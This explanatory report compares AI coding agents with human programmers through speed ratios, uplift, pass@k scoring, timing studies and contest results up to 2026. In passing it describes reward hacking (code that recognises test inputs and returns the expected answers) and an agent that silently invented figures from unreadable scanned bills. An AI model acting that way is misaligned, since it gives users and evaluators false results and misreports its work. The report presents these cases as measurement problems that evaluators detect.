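# How fast and how well AI coding agents program compared with people

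## What "faster than a human" means and how code is graded

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until it submits a result. Researchers have compared agents with human programmers by timing both on the same task, entering agents in contests, scoring them on standard sets of problems, and studying how using them affects working developers. The public often hears the findings as a single claim, that AI now programs faster than people. That claim combines three questions whose answers can differ widely.

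The speed ratio measures how quickly an agent finishes a given task. It is the time a person needs for the task divided by the time the agent needs. A separate question is how hard a task the agent can finish at all, however long it takes. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much sooner a person finishes a task with the agent's help than without it.

A hypothetical example shows how much speed and uplift can differ. A programmer would need 60 minutes to fix a fault in a billing system, and an agent produces a fix in 5, so the speed ratio is 12. When she uses the agent, she spends 10 minutes describing the fault, 5 waiting, 25 reading and testing the change, and 15 repairing what the agent got wrong. The total is 55 minutes, an uplift of about 1.09. But if one time in four she finds, after the 40 minutes of describing, waiting and checking, that the change is useless, she has to do the whole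 job herself. Those cases take 100 minutes each and raise her average to about 66. She is then slower with the agent than without it, although the speed ratio on the fixes that work is still 12.

An agent that works more slowly than she does can still save her labour. If it takes three hours over the same fix that takes her one, its speed ratio is one third. But if she spends only 15 minutes briefing it and checking the result, and does other work in between, it saves her 45 minutes of labour.

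AI coding agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Many models produce code much faster than a person can, but METR gives more weight to how few steps they take. They often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error, and they look things up less. METR does not publish exact times because these vary greatly with the company that runs the model and with the agent's set-up. Speed also varies with price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's customers can pay double to make its model Claude Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times as fast. That would raise the speed ratio without making the agent more able, though probably by less than 2.5 times, since agents spend part of their working time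 running programs.

METR measures difficulty with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. One of the measure's main authors stresses in a note for METR (2026) that these are hours of human labour. An agent that succeeds usually needs far fewer.

Measuring uplift requires timing people. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that further trains an existing AI model. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so this figure compares the two models but doesn't show how much either one helps.

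### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces, and produces new tokens one at a time. To turn the model into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness (also called a scaffold), which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and runs the ones it calls.

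If the task is to find out why a shop's website rounds prices wrongly, the harness sends the model that task and a list of tools for opening files, editing them and running commands. The model replies with a request to open the file containing the pricing code. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the record so far. The model then processes the whole record and makes its next request. It may run the program, get an error message, change a line and run the program again. The loop ends when the model submits a result or reaches a limit.

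That limit is usually a token budget, sometimes with a time limit as well. METR sets both and afterwards checks whether the token budget was large enough, because an agent that runs out partway through fails for a reason that has little to do with skill. Customers also pay by the token. Mowshowitz lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a run with two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $20, or $40 in fast mode. Input adds up quickly because every step sends the growing record through the model again.

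A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The same model may do better in one harness than in another. METR picks the harness for a new model by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks before the runs that count toward its results.

### Grading by hidden tests

A computer can grade thousands of coding answers by running them. A coding benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Each task has a statement for the agent to read and a set of hidden tests. The tests are small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. An attempt usually passes only if it passes every required test, so code that nearly works gets no credit.

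HumanEval is the best-known early example. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented its 164 small problems, each with the name and inputs of a Python function, a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting from zero, so 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, had a 17% chance of solving this on any one attempt, compared with 90% for adding one to every number in a list and 0.5% for undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. It solved 28.8% of the whole set on the first attempt.

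Earlier work mostly graded generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues abandoned this method because many different programs can do the same job, and they found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Benchmarks for agents also check whether code works, but on bigger jobs. In SWE-bench, for instance, the agent gets a real bug report from a Python project, and its change must make the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

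A pass shows that the code did what the tests check, but tests of this kind rarely check whether a colleague could read the code or would want it in the project. A fail can also mislead. Anthropic describes a flaw in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. If the instructions tell the agent to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, a good script can fail. When a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task. Benchmarks also tend to leave out work that a computer cannot easily grade, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count among the reasons why benchmark scores overstate what AI does in real jobs.

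### One attempt or several

Models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes.

One could estimate pass@k by making exactly k attempts and checking whether any of them passed, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues made n attempts at each task (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

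pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts every way of drawing k attempts from the n on record, and the top counts the draws that contain only failures. The fraction is thus the chance of drawing nothing but failures, and subtracting it from one leaves the chance of at least one success. Averaging over all tasks gives the benchmark score.

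Take 10 attempts with 3 successes. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to draw five attempts from the ten and 21 ways to draw five from the seven failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, about 92%. From k = 8 upwards it is 100%, because there are only seven failures to draw. (The tempting shortcut 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased; on average it comes out too low.)

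So the same ten runs can give a score of 30% or 92%, and anyone comparing a model with a person needs to know which score is being used. A person normally hands in one piece of work. A pass@5 score assumes that someone picks a correct attempt out of five, and Chen and colleagues call this picker an oracle, who knows the tests in advance. In their results, Codex-S, an improved version of Codex, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single attempt and 77.5% when hidden tests were used to pick from 100 attempts. It solved 44.5% when the pick was instead the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. Without hidden tests, the user often has to choose, and the time this takes reduces the uplift.

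Repeated attempts also reduce the speed ratio. If an agent takes 6 minutes on a task that takes a person 60, the ratio for a single attempt is 10. But if only 30% of attempts succeed, the agent needs 3.3 attempts on average, which take 20 minutes, and the ratio drops to 3. Any time spent checking whether each attempt worked lowers it further. Running the attempts in parallel saves time but multiplies the cost.

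Extra attempts raise the score only on tasks where an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For users who need the work to be right every time, Anthropic proposes a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

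The meaning of pass@1 has changed since 2021, when Codex wrote one draft per attempt. An agent today can write a draft, run it, and rewrite it twenty times within a single attempt. This is much closer to how people program, so an agent's pass@1 is fairer to compare with a person's result.

### Contamination, reward hacking and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer from that data, so its score may overstate how well it would do on a new task. Chen and colleagues wanted hand-written problems for HumanEval because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already contained solutions to many published problems.

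Reward hacking means getting a passing grade in an unintended way, without doing the task. For example, an agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The grade looks like any other pass, so evaluators have to search the record of the run. METR searches using language models and keywords, and people then review the flagged runs.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the top that it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks and cites HumanEval as one that saturated rapidly. Its definition of saturation does not include human performance. Models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

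### From 2023 to the end of 2026

In March 2023, short functions were still hard for the leading model, GPT-4. It solved 67.0% of HumanEval and 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site Leetcode, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The research group Epoch AI's database entry *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists the model's time horizon as 5 minutes 22 seconds, compared with 17 hours 25 minutes for the best model listed. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR (2026) was describing the later Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above Fable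 5.1" on tasks whose results can be checked.

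## Timing agents and people on the same task

METR's claim that agents are "several times faster" than people depends on which people it compares them with. METR pays contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Because the contractors don't know the project, METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, which would make agents look faster than they would against someone working on her own code. METR also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors. On the other hand, METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them as evidence that a task takes longer than the time already spent would raise the human times.

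### Studies with times for both sides

One of the best-matched comparisons comes from reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a program does from its compiled form alone. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. Both the models and the people could read the code but not run it, and the researchers scored their understanding on the same seven-point scale. Three models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) scored well enough on both programs to rule out being more than one point worse than the ten best people. These models averaged 10.5 minutes on one program and 11.1 on the other. The people took 75.0 and 46.6 minutes, so the models were 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast.

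Doria and colleagues chose the ten best people by points per minute, so the ratio against an average participant may well be higher. But the ratios also leave out the six models that did worse. Among the 17 runs that scored zero, about 70% made at most two useful tool calls and then submitted a full write-up with little or no evidence. Runs like these can be very short, so including them in an average would make agents look faster when they had only failed quickly.

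The records of the runs fit METR's explanation that agents take fewer steps. People kept rereading functions, while the strong agents jumped around the program, collected a lot of code and rarely looked at the same part twice. This works as long as the code fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1% of them, depending on the group of programs, would not fit into a window of a million tokens, so a ratio from two small programs may not hold for large ones.

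*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of work. It compared 48 hired freelancers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Only some of these tasks are programming in the usual sense, but the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including logos. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, but that figure overstates their advantage because one human action was often a few typed words, while one agent action could be an entire file. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 and $2.39.

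The agents' work was much worse, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. In one task, an agent couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. The price of a dollar or two doesn't include the cost of having someone check for such errors. These agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are out of date. The speed ratio is less dated, since it is in the same range as the ones Doria and colleagues found with much newer models, though the tasks are too different to show a trend.

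An agent can also take longer than a person. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks from the paper's study of human programmers. It took 6.6, 11.5 and 20.6 minutes, which was faster than people using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but slower than people using cartokit, a specialised tool that lets them manipulate the result directly. The comparison favoured the agent, because the researchers pasted in finished task descriptions, while the participants' times included writing their own prompts.

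Claims that agents are hundreds of times faster than people tend to use human times that nobody measured. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering, agent runs averaged 9 minutes, while engineers recalled spending 8 to 160 hours per task. Those figures would make the agents about 50 to over 1,000 times faster. But the engineers' hours may include working out what the problem was, whereas the agents received a structured request. All of the engineers' work met every passing threshold, compared with 79% of the agents' runs.

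Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. By that estimate, the agent was 6 to 49 times as fast if the engineer works 40 hours a week. In calendar time it was 24 to 204 times as fast, because it doesn't stop for nights and weekends. The model may have seen gotree's code in training.

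### Equal time instead of equal work

Researchers can also give agents and people the same amount of time and compare the results. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering environments. Agents did better than human experts when the time budget was short, but worse when it was long. No single speed ratio can describe this result, because the agents reached a modest standard sooner, while the experts went on to reach a higher one that the agents had not reached by the end.

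Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers provides a later comparison with far more people. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test, in which candidates optimise code for a simulated accelerator, a chip that speeds up AI computations. Over 1,000 candidates have completed it. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them within the two-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*, and earlier Claude models had beaten more than half. Job applicants have good reason to try hard, which makes them a stronger baseline than paid participants who only need to finish. But a tie after two hours doesn't show how quickly the model reached its score, or whether the model or the best candidates would do better with a full day.

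### How long agents run and what they cost

*Claude Code vs. Codex*, a comparison by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives recent times and costs. The score in this table is the firm's Coding Agent Index, which averages three benchmarks. Effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons. The Claude model ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex.

| Model and effort | Index score | Time per task | Cost per task |
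|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 56 | 2.2 hours | $44.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 58 | 53.3 min | $15.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 58 | 31.3 min | $7.51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 48 | 13.4 min | $2.49 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 53 | 25.1 min | $5.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 53 | 16.5 min | $3.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 36 | 7.8 min | $0.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, extra high | 50 | 12.6 min | $0.90 |

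The same model can take ten times as long at one effort setting as at another. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 takes four times as long and costs six times as much as at high effort, and it scores two points lower. A speed ratio for "Fable 5.2" is therefore ambiguous unless the setting is given.

The averages come from three attempts at each of 322 tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, failed attempts score zero but still add to the time and cost. A successful result therefore takes more time and money than the averages in the table. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* says the time excludes starting the environment and grading the result, and the cost excludes infrastructure, engineering and supervision. Neither figure includes the time people spend writing the request or reading the code. The index has no human times, so it can't be used on its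 own to compare agents' speed with people's.

How long an agent runs also depends on how long the user tells it to work, and some models respond to this far more than others. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on a task for a stated period, then repeated the task with longer periods. When the stated period was 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra ran 12.1 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. Some of the extra time was idle. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then waited. The Decoder reports one run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, on a task that required rebuilding a whole program.

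### The effective speed-up

A speed ratio leaves out the time users spend instructing the agent, checking its work and dealing with failures. In the study by Wang and colleagues, some freelancers chose to use AI tools. Those who handed a whole task to AI took 17.7% longer than those who used no AI, partly because they had to check and debug the AI's work.

A simple formula puts these costs together. Suppose a programmer needs h minutes for a task and an agent needs a minutes. She spends r minutes instructing the agent and checking its result, which is good with probability p. If the result is bad, she throws it away and does the whole task herself, which takes another h minutes. This happens in a share 1 − p of cases, so the average time per task is a + r + (1 − p)h. Dividing her unaided time by this gives the effective speed-up:

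h / (a + r + (1 − p)h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer takes 120 minutes to do a task herself (h), an agent takes 20 (a), and she takes 15 to review its result (r). The agent is 6 times as fast, but she has to do the task herself when its result is bad. If half the results are good, the average time is 20 + 15 + 60 = 95 minutes, a speed-up of about 1.3. If 90% are good, the average is 47 minutes, a speed-up of about 2.6. She saves time on average only if the share of good results (p) is above (a + r)/h, which is 29% here.

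The success rate matters more than the agent's speed in this example. At p = 0.5, an agent that worked twice as fast would raise the speed-up from about 1.3 to 1.4, while halving the failures would raise it to more than 1.8. Even if the agent were instant and never failed, her own 15 minutes would cap the speed-up at 8. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, identifies this cap as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

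*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, applies the same formula to real data. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, so most of the work is not programming. Experts reported needing 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its output 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every output and redoes the tasks where the model's work wasn't preferred, the speed-up is 1.12. GPT-4o, an older model, was 327 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its output only 12.5% of the time. Using it would have slowed the experts down, with a speed-up of 0.87.

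### Where the formula's assumptions fail

Programmers often repair bad code instead of starting again, so treating a failed result as worthless is the harshest assumption. If a repair takes a quarter of the original time, the speed-up in the illustration at p = 0.5 rises from 1.3 to 2.4. Using the GDPval figures, Lijo varies the time needed to fix a failure from zero to that of a full redo and gets a speed-up for GPT-5 between 1.12 and 3.56.

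The lower end of that range looks too pessimistic because Patwardhan and colleagues count every output that doesn't beat the expert's as a failure. When they had other experts rate the losing outputs, the experts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If only that share of the losing outputs had to be redone, people would redo at most 18% of tasks, and the formula would give a speed-up of at least 2.2.

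Someone who gets a bad result can also ask the agent to try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, she needs 1/p attempts on average, and the speed-up is ph/(a + r). This is 1.7 at p = 0.5 in the illustration, and 1.39 for GPT-5 on GDPval. Real attempts are not independent, however. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time, and retrying those only adds to the time lost. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve her instructions after a failure and get quicker at checking.

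Using one success rate for all tasks makes the formula overstate the speed-up. GPT-5 and the other models in GDPval won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so failures are more common on the tasks that take longest to redo. Suppose half of the programmer's tasks take 60 minutes and the agent succeeds on 90% of them, while the other half take 180 minutes and it succeeds on 50%. Putting the averages (120 minutes and 70%) into the formula gives a speed-up of 1.7, but calculating each group separately gives 1.4.

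Checking time also varies. In Lijo's model, it grows with the logarithm of the error rate when a person weighs the time spent checking against the harm from a missed error. With Lijo's example value of five minutes to find an error, a fall in failures from 50% to 10% saves eight minutes of checking. The speed-up at p = 0.9 would then be 3.1 instead of 2.6.

The formula also assumes that she catches every bad result. If she catches only four in five at p = 0.5, she redoes less work and the speed-up appears to rise from 1.3 to 1.4, but one result in ten now goes out wrong. Lijo tested the effect of careless checking with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. No errors got through when the instructions gave the true rate, but when they gave it as 3%, the reviewer checked much less and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time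 values set in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later damage. The reviewer was a single model, so the results are weak evidence about people, but anyone whose work is timed has the same incentive to check less.

### Running agents in parallel

The formula also counts the agent's working time as idle time for the programmer. If she does something else during that time, it no longer counts as her labour, and her output per hour of her own labour rises by a factor of h / (r + (1 − p)h). In the illustration, this factor is 1.6 at p = 0.5 and 4.4 at p = 0.9.

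Adding more agents doesn't necessarily raise this further. At p = 0.9, each task takes 27 minutes of her time, with 15 spent instructing the agent and checking its work and an average of 12 spent redoing failures. One agent that finishes a task every 20 minutes already produces more than she can handle, so a second would only lengthen the queue.

Running slow agents in parallel can greatly increase throughput (the amount of work finished per hour), even when no single task gets done sooner. If the agent needs three hours per task instead of 20 minutes, it is slower than the programmer, with a speed ratio of two thirds. But seven such agents would keep her fully busy, and she would get through 4.4 times as much work as she could alone, ignoring time lost switching between tasks.

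Work that a computer can check avoids much of this limit, but not all of it. METR's evaluation of a new model takes about 1,000 runs, which in theory could finish in about a day. In practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and several people must review the runs flagged for possible reward hacking. Shared systems can also become a constraint. Anthropic reports that source control, the system that stores and combines code changes, became its biggest development bottleneck as the number of changes it merged per day grew more than tenfold. The company took five months to move to a new system.

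## Programming contests against human competitors

Programming contests provide a better human baseline than most timing studies. Hundreds of trained competitors with public rankings do their best on the same problems within the same time limit, and hidden tests grade every entry the same way. The problems are new, so a system that competes live can't have seen them in training.

The two sides still don't compete on equal terms. Contests limit time and the number of submissions but not computing power, so an AI system can write thousands of programs for a problem and submit only the most promising. Developers also tend to run their systems alongside the official contest, sometimes with nobody supervising. Like RE-Bench, a contest fixes the time, so it mostly compares how much each side gets done.

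### How the main contests work

A typical contest problem is short and self-contained. For example, a program might be given a list of a million numbers and two seconds to count the pairs that add up to zero. Comparing every number with every other takes about 500 billion steps, far too many for the time limit. Going through the list once, while keeping count of the numbers already seen, takes only a few million. Both programs are easy to write, so the hard part is thinking of the faster method.

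The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an individual contest for high-school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with five hours per day. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, so the slow program above might earn the points for short lists. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal.

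In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. A program earns credit only if it passes every test. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with the lower penalty time. Penalty time is the sum of the minutes a team took to solve each problem, plus 20 minutes for each wrong submission on a problem it eventually solved.

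Codeforces is a website that holds frequent live contests and rates everyone who takes part. AtCoder, a Japanese site, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo each year. The finals have an algorithm division, where answers are right or wrong, and a heuristic division for optimisation problems, where a better solution earns a better score. *ALE-Bench* (2025) turns 40 of AtCoder's heuristic problems into a benchmark. In one, the program must choose a set number of delivery requests from a large collection and plan the shortest route that visits each pickup before its drop-off. The original contests lasted from four hours to about two weeks.

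### What a rating means

Codeforces uses an Elo-type rating, a system best known from chess. If A has rating R_a and B has rating R_b, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

For a contestant rated 1,900 against one rated 1,500, the power of ten is 10⁻¹, or 0.1, so the chance is 1/1.1, about 91%. The chance depends only on the difference between the ratings, so any 200-point lead gives 76% and equal ratings give 50%.

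To rate a model, researchers can run it on the problems of past contests and work out where it would have placed. *Solvita* (2026) describes one way to turn that place into a rating, by finding the rating at which the expected number of people ahead of the model matches the actual number. Suppose three people rated 2,400, 2,000 and 1,600 took part, and the model finishes behind only the strongest. If the model's rating were 2,000, the three would have chances of 91%, 50% and 9% of beating it, for an expected 1.5 people ahead of it, which is too many. At a rating of about 2,210, the chances are 75%, 23% and 3%, which add up to roughly one person, so this is the model's rating for that contest. Researchers then combine the estimates from many contests.

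A model's rating depends on how many attempts it gets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows up to eight submissions per problem over 40 Codeforces rounds and accounts for the expected penalties for wrong ones. Other evaluations let a model write thousands of drafts before it submits anything. The method also can't rate a model that beats everyone, because no finite rating brings the expected number of people ahead of it down to zero, so researchers have to adopt a convention for scoring a win.

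### From AlphaCode to o3

Early systems made up for weak models by producing huge numbers of programs. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) wrote up to a million candidates per problem, and a hand-designed procedure picked ten to submit. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). General-purpose models such as GPT-4 did much worse without this kind of sampling and selection.

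OpenAI then made fast progress with reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It tested them on simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, later than anything in the models' training data, using the full tests and realistic time and memory limits.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
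| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, which is o1 with more training on programming | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8th |

By the Elo formula, o3 had a 95% chance of finishing ahead of the best version of o1-ioi. Better selection among o1-ioi's programs had added 407 points without any change to the model. o3 didn't need a hand-designed selection procedure because it had learned to check its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was simple but slow, and compared the two programs' outputs.

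OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI under the same limits as the contestants, with ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. The system generated thousands of candidate programs for each problem. It then wrote test inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups using test results and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 points on average.

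When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model could write programs good enough for gold, but the selection procedure had failed to select them. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with only 50 submissions. OpenAI chose these from 1,024 programs per problem by simply taking the ones on which the model had spent the most computation.

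### Gold-medal scores in 2025

At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, 2025). It competed in a separate online track under the same time limit and 50-submission cap as the contestants. OpenAI had not trained a model for the event. It combined several general-purpose models, any one of which would probably have done worse alone. In *LiveOIBench*, which compares 34 models with human contestants on recent olympiad problems, GPT-5 was the best model and beat most contestants, but not the top medallists.

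A few weeks later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to standings on the contest-results site CPHOF. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system had the same five hours as the teams and that an official judge graded its submissions in parallel with theirs. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that the system could run code but had no internet access. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. A human team with the same eight failed submissions would have received 160 minutes of penalty time but still won.

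Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the 12 problems under the same time limit as the teams, working remotely and starting ten minutes after them. Google DeepMind (2025) gives its combined time as 677 minutes. The University of Tokyo's team also solved ten, with a penalty time of 1,116 minutes, about 1.6 times as long. Contests rarely allow such a direct comparison of speed, but copies of a model can work on all 12 problems at once, while the three students on a team share one keyboard.

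Google's and OpenAI's systems took part under ICPC rules and supervision but were not official competitors, according to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025).

Later models could reach gold without running any code. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports a test in which models saw only the problem statements from five ICPC contests held in late 2025, including the World Finals. Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems in at least one of eight attempts, enough for a gold medal in all five contests. The 2026 World Finals have not yet taken place. The Dubai Media Office announced them for November 2026 in *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

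### Optimisation contests

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who once worked at OpenAI, beat OpenAI's model to win the heuristic division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in optimisation. The model came second, ahead of the 11 other people. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the contestants, and that OpenAI sponsored the event. Dębiak overtook the model late in the contest and said afterwards that he was "completely exhausted". His score was about 9.5% higher than the model's, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

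Optimisation contests suit a system that can keep trying, since every small improvement raises the score. The Japanese company Sakana AI built ALE-Agent for them. The company's paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent placed 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live AtCoder contest. The agent later won a four-hour AtCoder contest with 804 human participants. Sakana AI attributes the win to heavy use of several leading models during the contest, and says the agent found a better method than the one the problem setters intended.

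### The 2026 contests

OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026. The heuristic final consisted of one problem over two days. Contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and couldn't submit overnight, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. The organisers had picked a problem they expected to favour people, but OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak said he thought people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that the number is hard to predict. If he is right, the system reached that score more than twice as fast as some of the best people in the world could.

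In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems for the full 8,300 points. The best of the 12 human competitors solved three and scored 4,300, and none of them solved problems C or E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours the system had failed several times on the two hardest problems, D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later still. In earlier contests, it had usually finished everything within an hour. Dębiak concluded that AI can now make progress on a problem over several hours, whereas before it either found a solution quickly or got nowhere.

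The system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, run without internet access in a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the event as an exhibition match. OpenAI sponsored the event, as it had the year before. But the competitors were among the strongest in the world, and the problems were new.

The 2026 IOI followed in August. Xu Qiwen had the highest score among nearly 400 students, 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia ran their own system during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4, above both Xu's score and the gold threshold of 361.12. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. The team kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions,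 but used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Nvidia's system relies on feedback. For each problem it writes 200 programs, submits ten dissimilar ones, gets their scores on each subtask, and uses these to write the next 200. In the fifth and last round it writes 1,000 programs and again submits ten. In tests on the 2025 problems, a version of the system averaged 344 points after one round and 502 after five. People also learn from their scores during the contest, but they can't write 1,800 programs for a problem. The win over the top student was fairly narrow. In five runs after the contest with a more general version of the system, scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest would have been just below Xu's.

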